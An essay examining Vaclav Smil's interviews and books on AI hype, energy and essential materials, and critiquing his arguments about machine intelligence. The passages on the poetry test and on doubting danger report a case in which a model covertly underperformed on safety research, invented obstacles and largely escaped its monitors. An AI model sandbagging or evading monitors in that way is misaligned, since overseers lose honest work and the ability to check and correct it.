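# Vaclav Smil's interviews on artificial intelligence and technology hype

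## Smil's interviews and how the press presented them

Vaclav Smil (born 1943) is a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy, food and materials. His books are mostly about quantities, such as how much coal, steel, fertiliser or grain the world uses, and how long it takes to change that. People also cite him as a sceptic about artificial intelligence and Silicon Valley's promises in general. Some of what he has said and written supports that description, but his best-known interviews are about climate and energy, and some of them never mention AI.

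Smil grew up in the mountains of Bohemia, studied natural sciences at Charles University in Prague, and left Czechoslovakia with his wife in 1969, the year after Soviet tanks ended the Prague Spring. After a two-year doctorate at Penn State, he joined the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, where he is now an emeritus professor. Penguin Random House credits him with more than forty books on its author page, *Vaclav Smil*. His own count had reached forty-eight by early 2024, according to David Owen's New Yorker profile, *Vaclav Smil and the Value of Doubt* (2024). Bill Gates once wrote that he looks forward to a new Smil book as other people look forward to a Star Wars film, and interviewers have repeated the line ever since. Smil dislikes interviews and thinks his books contain all that anyone needs to know about him. When the energy writer Robert Bryce invited him onto a podcast, Smil declined,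 so Bryce recorded the episode without him and read aloud from an interview Smil had given to the New York Times.

Three books matter most here. *How the World Really Works* (2022), a bestseller, explains where energy, food and basic materials come from. It led to three of the interviews below. *Invention and Innovation* (2023) is a history of failure and hype, meaning claims for an invention that run far ahead of what anyone has shown to work at scale. It led to one interview. *Size* (2023) is about proportion in nature and design. It led to none, though Owen begins his profile with its remarks on rubber flip-flops.

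### The interviews, 2019 to 2023

The earliest of the well-known interviews came before all three books. Jonathan Watts (2019) interviewed Smil for the Guardian about *Growth*, a study of almost 200,000 words on how everything from microbes to megacities expands and then stops expanding. The headline was a quotation: *Growth must end. Our economist friends don't seem to realise that*. Watts suggested that Smil debunks techno-optimists, people who expect new inventions to solve the main problems of energy, food and environment. Watts's description of them as trusting in "smarter computers" was the closest the interview came to AI. Smil agreed that this was a fair summary and went straight on to the state of the biosphere.

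David Barnard, the president of the University of Manitoba, asked Smil directly what he thought of AI, and Smil called it one of many hypes. The interview probably took place at about the same time, judging by its count of 42 books. It was published as *Conversation with a Visionary* in UM Today, a university publication, where far fewer people will have seen it than the newspaper interviews.

David Marchese's interview for the New York Times Magazine appeared in April 2022, a couple of weeks before *How the World Really Works* went on sale in the United States. UM Today, the university's news site, reprinted his introduction under the magazine's headline, *This Eminent Scientist Says Climate Activists Need to Get Real* (2022). Marchese wrote that the book puts materials (cement, steel, plastics and ammonia) back at the base of modern life, in place of "electronic flows of data", and that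 it rebukes people who want rapid decarbonisation. The headline covered only the second point, as did most of the conversation. Marchese asked whether decarbonisation should be the goal at all, and then about renewable grids, natural gas and the war in Ukraine. Smil himself brought up the target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions 45 per cent by 2030, and said that people who set such deadlines do not appreciate the size of the task. He also complained about exaggerated promises of invention, but his example was 3-D printing, and he asked whether Marchese had seen any printed houses or cars. Neither man mentioned AI. Three days later, the site Hot Air also treated the interview as a climate story, in *This professor says the transition to green energy will take longer* (2022).

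That September, Russ Mitchell (2022) interviewed Smil by email for the Los Angeles Times in *The energy historian who says rapid decarbonization is a fantasy*. Smil's first answer is much less certain than the headline. Mitchell asked how to think about energy in a debate between catastrophists and techno-utopians. Smil wrote that certainty about complex affairs is counterproductive, and he recommended doable steps such as wasting less food and driving lighter cars. He dismissed miraculous solutions, naming hydrogen and controlled fusion but not AI. When Mitchell suggested that he considers a fast switch to renewables a delusion, Smil replied, "It's not a matter of belief," and pointed to the size and inertia of the energy system. Mitchell also reported that Smil says he avoids journalists because too many of them have portrayed him as a tool of Big Oil.

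Jason Mitchell, who runs research on responsible investment at the fund manager Man Group, pursued Smil for several years before interviewing him by video at a company conference on 22 September 2022. He released the recording that December as a podcast, *A Sustainable Future: Vaclav Smil, author of How the World Really Works* (2022). Mitchell began by asking whether the world can speed up the energy transition. Smil answered that fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of the world's primary energy in 1994 and 82 per cent in 2022, a fall of four percentage points in 28 years. Getting to zero by 2050 would take a fall of 82 points in the next 28 years, about twenty times the pace, and Smil said he knew of no historical parallel. Mitchell described the episode as a discussion of net zero and past energy transitions, and AI does not come up in that description or in Smil's opening answer.

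Pictet, the Swiss private bank, interviewed Smil about his book *Invention and Innovation* and published the interview on 6 December 2023 as *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*. The interviewer asked for the most overhyped inventions of recent years, "perhaps specifically in the climate and energy space". Smil named nuclear fusion, small modular reactors (nuclear reactors of tens to a few hundred megawatts that companies hope to build in factories) and the storage of carbon dioxide in mantle rock. He did not mention AI in the interview, but this is weak evidence about his opinion, because the interviewer had steered the question toward climate and energy. In 2024 he directly attacked the claims made for AI in *Innovation with grains of salt*, an essay for the same bank.

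Searches turned up no Guardian interview with Smil from 2022 or 2023, and no Financial Times interview from any year.

### McKibben and the argument over realism

Bill McKibben, the American climate writer and campaigner, replied angrily to the Marchese interview in his newsletter. He complained that "realism" is the high ground in politics, which people use to bombard new ideas, and he thought Smil had no special right to it. He argued that the slow shifts from wood to coal and from coal to oil were a poor guide to the next one, because engineers had cut the price of renewable energy by 90 per cent in a decade. Nobody had needed to give up wood in a hurry either, whereas India and Pakistan were in a heatwave the week he wrote. With enough political will, he argued, change could come as fast as tank production did at the start of the Second World War.

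Smil and McKibben disagree less about the numbers than their tone suggests. McKibben grants that halving emissions by 2030 is at the very edge of what is technically possible and almost certainly out of reach politically. They disagree about how an unreachable target affects people. Smil told Marchese that the world will miss the target and that people will then ask what the point was; he called such goals "delusional". McKibben thinks that pressing for the fastest possible change gets the world further, sooner. Neither offers evidence on that question, though most of their disagreement depends on it. McKibben was also annoyed that the interviewer had called him America's leading climate catastrophist, but Marchese was quoting Smil, who had used the phrase in a paper on natural gas.

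Smil complained that Marchese kept pressing him to take a side on climate change. Marchese had asked whether it was an imminent catastrophe, and later whether it threatened civilisation. Smil would neither deny the problem nor say the world would end by next Monday. He suggested that living in New York had given Marchese the habit of pushing people to one side or the other, and said the world needs "the dull, factually correct and accurate middle".

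McKibben replies that a middle position makes sense in a dispute between two groups of people, but that here the other party is physics, which can't be negotiated with. This is a good argument against splitting the difference between two opinions, but a weaker one against Smil, who seems to mean little more by "middle" than getting the quantities right. However, Smil also told Marchese that solutions never come from extremes, and he gave no reason why the correct quantities should always lie between them.

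### Two profiles in early 2024

Arno Kopecky (2024) had to write *Vaclav Smil Is Fed Up*, a profile for the Canadian magazine The Walrus, without an interview. Smil answered his request in under two hours with seven paragraphs that did not quite refuse, and later declared the whole correspondence private. Through MIT Press, one of his publishers, Smil said that he just writes books, as plumbers fix pipes, and would like people to ignore him.

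Kopecky went to hear Smil speak in Vancouver on 25 September 2023, at a dinner sponsored by a large gas producer, an oil-and-gas trade association and Shell. In the question period, he raised McKibben's argument that America's industrial effort in the Second World War showed that societies can change very quickly. "We are not in mortal danger," Smil replied. Kopecky concluded that Smil had crossed from realism into cynicism, and suggested that Smil's battle against wishful thinking had made him an unwitting spokesman for the industry.

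Some of Kopecky's own reporting contradicts this verdict. At the same dinner, Smil called carbon capture, which Shell has embraced, "the stupidest solution". *Growth*, as Kopecky points out, ends with a plea for major steps before 2100 to keep the biosphere habitable, which an oil company would be unlikely to make. Other reporting supports the verdict. Guests repeatedly asked Smil to name one thing that had gone right, or could, and by Kopecky's account he would not. The verdict concerns climate. Kopecky describes Smil as fed up with several things, including the press, other academics and the decline of Canada, but AI is not one of them.

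Kopecky also wrote that Smil had recently stopped giving interviews to journalists. Owen, however, got a long telephone call and almost daily emails for most of a month, although Smil discouraged a visit, saying that nobody ever flies to Manitoba. In the New Yorker's subheading, Smil takes on "environmental catastrophists and techno-optimists", and Owen writes a fair amount about the second group. He explains Smil's view that the extraordinary progress of microchips has misled people into expecting energy technology to advance as quickly.

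AI comes up in that passage when Owen quotes a sentence from *Invention and Innovation*. In it, Smil reports a common claim that digitisation and advances in AI are already driving exponential growth in solar cells, batteries, electric cars and even urban farming. Smil also complained to Owen about America's "Barnumian approach to science and innovation", a reference to the showman P. T. Barnum. The impossible promises Owen lists there are nuclear fusion, high-temperature superconductivity and the colonisation of Mars.

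### Where the AI label came from

Reviewers of *How the World Really Works* did much to associate Smil with AI. Colin Summerhayes's short review for the magazine Geoscientist, also titled *How the World Really Works* (2022), quotes a passage in which Smil contrasts supplying water, crops and raw materials to billions of people with making a social media profile. The next sentence, "Artificial intelligence is not the answer, it's a distraction," is outside the quotation marks and is Summerhayes's own comment, but anyone skimming the review could easily attribute it to Smil.

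A reviewer for the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, kept closer to the book. The reviewer quotes Smil's statement that "no AI, no apps, and no electronic messages" will change the world's reliance on fossil fuels. Smil mentions AI here only in passing, as one of several technologies that cannot replace coal, oil and gas. The reviewer later lists delusions that Smil rejects, including the idea that techno-optimists are on the verge of an all-encompassing AI.

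Both reviewers took the subject of AI from the book itself, but a 2,000-word review can cover only part of a book, and a line about AI is more striking there than among chapters on fertiliser and cement. Achintya Rao's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* (2024), a Physics World piece on *Invention and Innovation*, similarly opens with the stories of endless progress that come out of Silicon Valley and sets Smil against them. Editors had presented him as a critic of Silicon Valley before. *Bill Gates' Guru*, Nathan Gardels's interview with Smil about an earlier book on materials, ran under a headline in which Smil declares himself unimpressed by Silicon Valley and says he owns no mobile phone.

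Later the label also appeared in titles. The foundation of a Spanish bank held a webinar in which Smil did speak about AI, specifically its demand for electricity, and advertised it as *Vaclav Smil: The Energy Reality Behind AI's Big Promises*. He took no part in You on AI's *Vaclav Smil — On AI*, a ten-chapter text with headings such as "Gigawatts and Gallons". The AI model Opus 4.6 wrote it as a simulation of how he might think, and a note to the reader states that Smil neither wrote nor endorsed it.

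## Whether AI is intelligent and whether its promises come true

Smil gave his most direct interview answer about AI to David Barnard, his university's president. UM Today (2018) lists the conversation in its archive under 24 October 2018, before the Guardian interview and the pandemic, and four years before ChatGPT. His remarks on computers have aged less well than his warning to Barnard that the world was "totally unprepared for any pandemic". He talked about AI hype and useful AI again in 2026, but in the 2018 answer he explains what he thinks intelligence is.

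When Barnard asked for his view of AI and its rapid expansion, Smil first described weeding machines, which have to tell a weed from a young seedling. He said people feed such a machine a thousand pictures of weeds from every angle and it picks out the right one, which makes it a "relatively simple learning program" with a great deal of storage. He put Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the same class, saying that its programmers had entered every chess move of the past thousand years and it simply remembered them. Smil said we will have AI when a machine stops wondering whether a molecule fits a protein and decides to read some poetry, and he did not see that coming "in anybody's lifetime".

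As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. A machine that only compares what it meets with stored examples is not intelligent.
2. Weeding machines and Deep Blue do nothing more than that.
3. An intelligent machine could drop the problem people had set it and choose to do something else.
4. No machine will do that in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Smil concludes that what people call AI is not AI, and that the excitement about it is hype.

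### Weeds, chess and poetry

The disagreement is partly about what "AI" means, as Smil acknowledged when he told Barnard that the weeding machine might be AI by Barnard's definition but not by his. There is little point in arguing with a definition, but Smil's account of how the machines work is a factual claim, and it is wrong about Deep Blue.

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, described how it worked in *Deep Blue* (2002). During the Kasparov match it examined an average of more than a hundred million positions a second. It followed possible moves and replies many turns ahead, scored the resulting positions on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, and played the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. It also had a memory. The team gave it a hand-made book of about 4,000 opening positions, and statistics from 700,000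 games between strong players influenced its early choices. So Smil was describing a real but minor part of Deep Blue. Most games between strong players reach a new position well before the end, and a machine that could only remember old games could not choose a move from there.

His description was also out of date by 2018. In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had announced AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess, played against itself without using any human games, and became stronger than the best existing chess software.

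Weed recognition depends on stored pictures, but only during training, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the network labels the pictures correctly. After that, the program no longer needs the pictures, and it has to classify plants that weren't in them. Smil's phrase "learning program" describes this better than his talk of terabytes. Someone could still argue that the program isn't intelligent, but not on the grounds that it looks things up.

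The poetry test is more interesting because it doesn't depend on a mistake about engineering. Smil is asking for a machine that has its own aims and can get bored with proteins. That is a reasonable thing to mean by intelligence, and many philosophers have meant something like it. But it tests what a machine wants, while most of the argument about AI is about what machines can do. A chemist who never reads poetry may still be a very good chemist. The test is also hard to apply. A programmer could make a machine stop at random and display a sonnet, which wouldn't count. The machine would have to stop for its own reasons, and an observer would have to be able to tell that it had.

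Progress in AI soon weakened Smil's protein example. Weeks after the interview appeared, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system specialized for predicting the shapes of proteins, came first in an international contest for that task. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The version released that year also predicts how small molecules bind to proteins, which is very nearly the question in Smil's example.

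By 2026 machines were doing original research in mathematics. In "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed about the limits of quantum computers. The result means, roughly, that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. An AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026). The proof-checking program Lean certified it, and human experts have since worked through it. The system could not have looked the proof up, because none existed before the run. It may well fail the poetry test, but if it does,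 that test does not measure the ability to do research.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported something a little closer to Smil's test. According to "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The drop went along with ethical doubts the model expressed. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and it is debatable whether this amounts to the model having aims of its own, but a machine that quietly stops trying at its task is at least a partial case of what Smil expected nobody alive to see.

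### Promises with dates on them

Smil's other argument about AI relies on the record of past promises rather than a theory of intelligence. *Invention and Innovation* (Smil, 2023) compares confident public promises with what happened. In 2017 people heard that the first mission to colonise Mars would leave in 2022. Completely self-driving cars were supposed to be everywhere by 2020, so that commuters could read or sleep on the way to work. AI was also supposed to have taken over all medical diagnosis by now. Computers had beaten the best players at chess and Go, so replacing radiologists with IBM's Watson was expected to be easy. Watson was a question-answering system that won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011 and that IBM then sold to hospitals. In January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling its Watson health business, which Smil takes as a sign that "doctors still matter".

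He mostly blames the news media, which he accuses of making "patently false promises" to readers who know little science and are bad with numbers. His best evidence comes from coverage of brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect neurons to machines. Researchers examined nearly four thousand news items from 2010 to 2017 and found that the coverage was overwhelmingly favourable and that a quarter of it contained extreme and highly improbable claims, including immortality within decades.

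The cases have held up unevenly. Smil writes that in 2022 there were no fully self-driving cars. That is true of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. General Motors stopped funding its own robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The forecast that Smil mocks was wrong about the date and badly wrong about "everywhere", but driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers when his book came out.

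Smil's doubts have held up better in radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American residency programmes were offering a record number of radiology posts. But the software does work. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with one in which a program scored every scan and sent most of the low-risk ones to a single radiologist. With the program, radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Doctors still matter, but Watson was a poor guide to what AI could do for them.

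Smil made the same argument in 2022 when he mocked 3-D printed houses and cars in his interview with Marchese. A few printed houses did exist, but he was right about the scale. Later that year, the builders ICON and Lennar started printing a hundred houses in Georgetown, Texas, but the United States completes more than a million homes a year. Local Motors, which had printed a car in front of a trade-show audience in 2014, went out of business in January 2022. In the book, Smil criticizes a 2022 advertisement in which the fund manager Franklin Templeton asked what would happen if growing your own clothes were as simple as printing your own car.

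A list like this proves that confident, widely reported forecasts can be worthless. It can't show that most promises fail, because that would require counting the promises that came true as well. Smil declines to do the count because a systematic review would be "both too long and too tedious", which is a surprising reason given that he has tallied the world's cement.

If newspapers announce a revolution for nearly every invention, they do so for those that succeed as well as those that fail, so we can't use the announcements to predict which will succeed. That is a good reason to ignore the hype about AI, but not a reason to expect AI to disappoint. To judge whether it will, we would have to examine the technology itself.

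Smil asks for a better balance between chasing stunning future gains and spreading what people already know how to do. He does not say that invention is pointless. One can agree with him about this balance and still think he has misjudged AI.

### Askonas and the cartoon of 1829

Jon Askonas started reading Smil's *Invention and Innovation* in sympathy with him and finished it "vehemently rejecting" his position. His review for American Affairs, *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (2023), uses the book's cover to argue against it. The cover shows an 1829 cartoon in which William Heath made fun of inventors and the investors they fooled. The cartoon includes a vacuum tube that carries passengers to Bengal, which Smil uses to show how old the idea behind Elon Musk's Hyperloop is. But Askonas points out that almost everything else Heath mocked came to pass within a hundred years, including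 the airship, the aeroplane and the automobile, so investors in 1829 could hardly have known that the tube was the one to avoid. He applies the same argument to AI, writing that airplanes and AI "alike were forever a decade away—until they weren't."

This is an effective reply to an argument that relies on a list of failures, but a cartoon is not a fair sample of inventions either. Railways and steamboats were already running in 1829, so some of Heath's predictions were not very daring.

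Smil thinks the great burst of invention in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries was a one-off and that slow improvement is normal, whereas Askonas blames the slowdown on fear, regulation and the mass media. His example is the airship, which would have lost to the aeroplane eventually but was finished off by newsreel footage of the Hindenburg disaster, in which 36 people died. He also borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people take on difficult projects only because they underestimate them, which suggests that some hype may be necessary. Askonas takes his title from his argument that if progress is naturally as slow as Smil says, unnecessary caution does even more damage.

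The claim that fear held back nuclear power is a better argument against caution than for optimism, because it doesn't show that fusion would have worked by now. Askonas says that data could help investigate whether the public hears more hype or more alarm. He complains that Smil hasn't done this, but he hasn't done it either.

Smil puts the gain in computing density at about 35 per cent a year for fifty years, against 1 or 2 per cent for things like crop yields, transport speeds and energy efficiency. He uses that gap to warn people against expecting batteries or power stations to improve like microchips. The warning is good, but the comparison matters more for AI than he acknowledges, because AI runs on microchips. By his own reasoning, AI is one of the few technologies for which the fast rate might be the right starting assumption, at least until physical limits slow it down.

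### The singularity

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to foresee. Its best-known proponent, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives examples of his forecasts, which include "more like 20,000 years of progress" in this century, no poverty or disease, and lives as long as we want.

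Smil rejects this briefly in *How the World Really Works*; Mindpicker, a reader's blog, reproduces the main passages. In the introduction he says the book will neither mourn a world about to end nor share the "infatuation" with AI's supposed power to transform everything soon. Near the end he writes that there can be no assurance of ultimate success and "no arrival at any singularity", but also no early end of days as long as people persevere with what they know. He does not name Kurzweil in these passages, but Askonas counts Kurzweil and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Homo Deus*, among Smil's "biggest bugbears" in the next book. Smil also mocks Harari's title ("Homo deus indeed!") in *How the World Really Works* when he looks at how rich countries coped with Covid-19.

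Smil also drew an argument about AI from the pandemic. According to an unsigned online summary of the book, he says that none of the celebrated digital powers prevented or controlled the disease, and that rich countries fell back on quarantine, a medieval method. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought humanity had become godlike by 2020, but it applies only to the tools of that year. Some new technology did help a great deal. Companies designed vaccines from the virus's genetic sequence and had them in use within a year. Genetics was the one field Smil had exempted when he told Barnard that the past fifty years had produced hardly any innovation worth mentioning.

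Smil makes a more general case against the singularity in *Growth*. *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a review in The New Atlantis, lists the singularity among his targets, and *Growth and civilisation*, a review for VoxEU, agrees with him that it is nonsense. Smil argues that all growth eventually slows, whether in trees, cities or oil production. A curve that looks exponential usually turns out to be the steep part of an S. This weakens forecasts of endless acceleration, but it does not show where the curve will flatten, and machine ability could level off far above ours. Smil also accepts that nobody can tell which kind of curve they are on while it is still unfolding. American oil production, for example, seemed to reach its final peak in the 1970s, but new drilling methods made it climb again decades later.

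That should have made him more careful with Barnard. In *How the World Really Works*, he advises readers to avoid dated prophecies and calls himself agnostic about the distant future, yet "Not in anybody's lifetime" is also a dated prophecy. Some children born in 2018 will probably live into the next century, so he was ruling something out for more than eighty years based on a weeding machine and a wrong account of Deep Blue.

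### Doubting capability and doubting danger

Smil does not mention AI escaping human control in his answer to Barnard or in the passages from his books discussed here, though he may have discussed it elsewhere in his nearly fifty books. Iancu Daramus, reviewing *How the World Really Works* for the LSE Review of Books, lists the singularity among the risks the book surveys, alongside viruses, diets and global warming. But in the passages above, Smil treats the singularity as a false promise rather than a threat.

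People who cite Smil as a reason not to worry about AI are therefore reading more into his argument than it contains. He doubts that machines will become truly intelligent, and if he is right, nobody needs to fear a truly intelligent machine for a long time. But his argument contains nothing about how such a machine would behave or whether people could stop it, so it offers no comfort if he is wrong. An argument that capable AI would be safe would need different premises, about the machine's goals and how well people can check on it.

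A person can think Kurzweil's paradise absurd and still fear a hostile AI. The New Republic's *The Prophet* explains that his singularity is a merger of people with machines, and that he has spent much of his career trying to replace the picture of AI as a hostile outsider, like the computer HAL in *2001*.

A machine would pass Smil's poetry test for intelligence if it dropped the work people had given it and did what it preferred. Such a machine would also be harder to control than one that kept working on proteins. In the GPT-6 Astra case, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect what the model was doing.

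Smil compares dangers by dividing deaths by hours of exposure, a method that would not help much with AI. By the online summary's figures, driving causes about 5 deaths per ten million hours, and terrorism in the United States several thousand times fewer. Daramus objects that such an average misleads for events that can suddenly multiply, and that intelligent people cause terrorism deliberately, unlike car crashes. Both objections would apply to a hostile AI, and the method would also put its risk at zero until the first deaths. But Smil does not rely only on past deaths. He takes seriously the chance of a giant solar storm like the one in 1859, which could wreck electricity grids for years, and cites estimates of up to nearly 2 per cent a decade. Astronomers can base such estimates on a long record of the sun's behaviour, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

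## Why Smil puts food and materials before electronics

Smil would probably rank AI low even if he thought it was intelligent, because he ranks inventions by what would happen to people who lost them. People could live without phones and social media, but not without wheat and steel. He has made versions of this point in interviews for years, usually without mentioning AI.

When Gardels asked whether technology would save the planet, Smil said that, software aside, Silicon Valley's contribution to human progress had been "pretty dismal". Its electronics, he said, depend on an electricity system about 130 years old that runs mainly on fuels such as coal and gas. He told Watts in 2019 that it was nonsense to think economies could grow without using more materials. In *Want Not, Waste Not* (2021), Gardels asked whether a digital economy might help poor countries catch up. Smil answered that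 civilisation depends on steel, cement, plastics, copper and ammonia (used to make fertiliser), and "There is no digitalization in that." Even a steelworks with digital controls needs ore to be mined and smelted.

Steven Cherry interviewed Smil about the same book, *Grand Transitions*, for IEEE Spectrum's podcast Fixing the Future. Cherry introduced the subject by citing an economist who thinks only one of three industrial revolutions mattered, the one from about 1870 to 1914, and who largely discounts the information revolution. Smil also talked about steel in the Marchese interview, but there he was making a point about politics. He said that smelting it takes a certain amount of carbon or hydrogen, whatever Mao, Putin or Trump may say.

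Smil makes this argument more fully in *The Modern World Can't Exist Without These Four Ingredients*, a 2022 Time article adapted from *How the World Really Works*. He points out that before the 1970s rich countries had plenty of food, comfort, schooling and medicine without personal computers, but could not have had these things without several materials that few people think about.

### The four pillars

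Smil ranks materials by how indispensable they are, how widely people use them and how much of them people need. He calls the top four the pillars of modern civilisation. The quantities below are the 2019 figures in *How the World Really Works*.

| Material | World use, 2019 | Main uses | Where fossil fuels come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 4.5 billion tonnes | Concrete for buildings, roads and dams | Coal dust, petroleum coke or heavy oil heats the kilns |
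| Steel | 1.8 billion tonnes | Buildings, vehicles, tools, machines | Coke made from coal smelts the ore |
| Plastics | 370 million tonnes | Pipes, packaging, medical supplies | Oil and gas supply raw material and energy |
| Ammonia | 150 million tonnes | Mostly nitrogen fertiliser | Natural gas supplies hydrogen and heat |

Making these four materials takes about 17 per cent of the world's primary energy and causes about 25 per cent of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. Making steel alone took about 34 exajoules in 2019 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), or about 19 billion joules per tonne of steel, as much energy as in 0.7 tonnes of good coal.

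Smil gives the ammonia figure as 150 million tonnes in the book and 180 million in Time. The smaller figure most likely counts only the nitrogen, which makes up about 82% of ammonia's weight. Ammonia has the smallest tonnage of the four materials by either figure, but Smil puts it first because so many people depend on it for food.

Every living cell needs nitrogen, and air is nearly 80 per cent nitrogen, but the atoms in air come in tightly bonded pairs that plants can't use. Lightning and some bacteria, including those in the roots of peas and beans, can split the pairs. Factories do it with heat and pressure. They react natural gas with steam to get hydrogen, then pass the hydrogen and nitrogen from the air over an iron catalyst, at several hundred degrees and more than a hundred atmospheres, to form ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). Since ammonia is a gas, manufacturers usually turn it into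 something easier to spread, such as granules of urea, made by adding carbon dioxide. In the field, soil microbes convert the urea into forms of nitrogen that roots can absorb. The plant builds protein from it, and people eat the protein in bread or in the meat of an animal that ate the grain.

The world's cropland receives 210 to 220 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from all sources, including manure, crop residues, beans and rain. Factories supply 110 million tonnes, slightly more than half. Smil thinks farmers who relied on recycled waste and crop rotation could feed about 3 billion people on mostly plant-based diets, but could not feed nearly 8 billion on today's mixed diets. In *Smil Discussion Group*, a set of Stanford slides on this chapter, Delwel estimates that 3.2 to 4 billion people depend on synthetic ammonia.

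That number depends on what people eat and throw away. Crops absorb less than half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and the world loses at least a third of its food. Reason's *Civilization Runs on Ammonia, Plastic, Steel, and Cement*, a review of the book, adds that Americans consume 220 pounds of meat per person each year, compared with 85 pounds in France. With less waste and less meat, the world would need much less ammonia, but it would still need a lot.

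### One winter tomato

To show how much fossil fuel goes into food, Smil converts all the energy used into an equivalent volume of diesel. A kilogram of American wheat takes about 100 millilitres. His most memorable example is a tomato from a heated plastic greenhouse in Almería, in southern Spain, on sale in a Scandinavian supermarket:

- Growing a kilogram of these tomatoes takes more than 500 millilitres, against 150 in an unheated greenhouse.
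- With transport to Scandinavia, the total comes to about 650 millilitres.
- A medium tomato weighs 125 grams, an eighth of a kilogram, so its share is about 81 millilitres, or five and a half tablespoons.

Some of this oil stands for other inputs, such as the natural gas used to make the fertiliser. At 36.9 megajoules per litre, the figure Ireland quotes from the book in *Energy Factoid*, the total is about 700 kilocalories, while the tomato contains about 25.

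The tomato example effectively shows how much the food supply depends on fossil fuels, but nobody would starve if Swedes went without tomatoes in January. By Smil's own test, winter tomatoes are inessential, like phones. The wheat and ammonia examples show that people can't do without the food supply. Farming and fishing themselves use only about 4 per cent of the world's energy.

### Lighter phones, more phones

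Dematerialisation is the idea that economies need less material as technology, especially electronics, improves. In the introduction to *How the World Really Works*, Smil describes "data worshippers" who expect dematerialisation, "powered by artificial intelligence", to end our dependence on metals and minerals.

Smil replies that people confuse using less material in each product with using less in total. Total use can still rise if the number of products grows faster than the weight of each one falls. He gave Gardels the example of mobile phones. The average mobile weighed 600 grams in 1990, when there were 11 million of them, and 118 grams in 2011, when there were nearly six billion (the published interview has "six million", which must be a misprint). Their combined weight therefore rose from under 7,000 tonnes to more than 700,000. Cars and houses have not even become lighter or smaller.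 The average American house grew from 1,000 square feet in 1950 to 2,500.

The arithmetic is right, but phones are an odd example. Hardly anyone had one in 1990, so the total was bound to rise. 700,000 tonnes is also less than 0.05 per cent of annual steel production. If phones saved even a little steel or paper elsewhere, they could easily offset their own weight. Smil doubts that they do. He told Gardels that people had once expected computers to bring a paperless office, but that paper consumption had tripled in the previous twenty years.

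Andrew McAfee disagrees in *More from Less* (2019), arguing that the United States has been using less steel, copper and fertiliser in total while its economy grew, partly thanks to computers. But Tommy Wiedmann and colleagues found in 2015 that much of the apparent saving in rich countries disappears once one counts the materials that went into their imports. World cement production has fallen since 2021, to about 4 billion tonnes in 2024 by the US Geological Survey's estimate, mainly because China is building fewer flats. Electronics had little to do with the fall. So far Smil is right about the world as a whole, although this doesn't prove that total material use can never fall.

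### Indispensable and important

Put together, his argument goes something like this:

1. Billions of people would die without modern food production, and modern economies would stop without the four materials.
2. People could manage without microchips, as rich countries did until the 1970s.
3. Electronics can't replace food or materials, and haven't reduced the total that people use.
4. So food and materials matter more than electronics, AI included.

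The claim about microchips is the weak point in Smil's argument. People also managed without synthetic ammonia until 1913, when there were fewer than two billion of them. It became indispensable because the population then grew by billions of people who eat food grown with it. Chips may be becoming indispensable in the same way. Smil himself credits them with bringing globalisation to its highest stage, and a world that lost every chip tomorrow would struggle to run its ports, power grids and ammonia plants. He could answer that people might relearn how to run a port with paper and telephones, whereas wheat will always need nitrogen. That is a real difference, but people would go very hungry while they relearned.

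Even if all the premises are true, they don't show that AI is unimportant. Oxygen is more indispensable than ammonia, but ammonia still matters. When Fritz Haber first made ammonia from its elements in 1908, anyone ranking inventions by how much people would miss them would have put his process near the bottom. Smil now calls ammonia synthesis the most momentous technical advance in history.

Smil also complains that "the proverbial best minds do not go into soil science" or try to make better cement, because handling information pays better. He may well be right that these fields are neglected, but he can't show it from the tonnage of cement. He would need to compare what one more clever person could achieve in soil science and in software.

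### Smartphones against grain

Smil returned to the comparison in *How to Feed the World* (2024). According to The American Scholar's *Food for Thought*, the smartphone market and the world's rice and wheat harvest were each worth about $400 billion. Losing the phones would be very inconvenient, but losing the two grains, which supply 35 per cent of the world's food energy, would cause famines on an unprecedented scale. In *What happens to everything else if the food system fails*, an article for an animal-feed company, Anghelescu puts the 2024 figures at $441 billion for phones and $533 billion for grain.

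Smil is right that the market price of a harvest is a poor measure of its total value, meaning what people would lose without it. Grain is cheap because it is plentiful. Its price reflects what buyers will pay for one more tonne, and would rise sharply if much of the grain disappeared.

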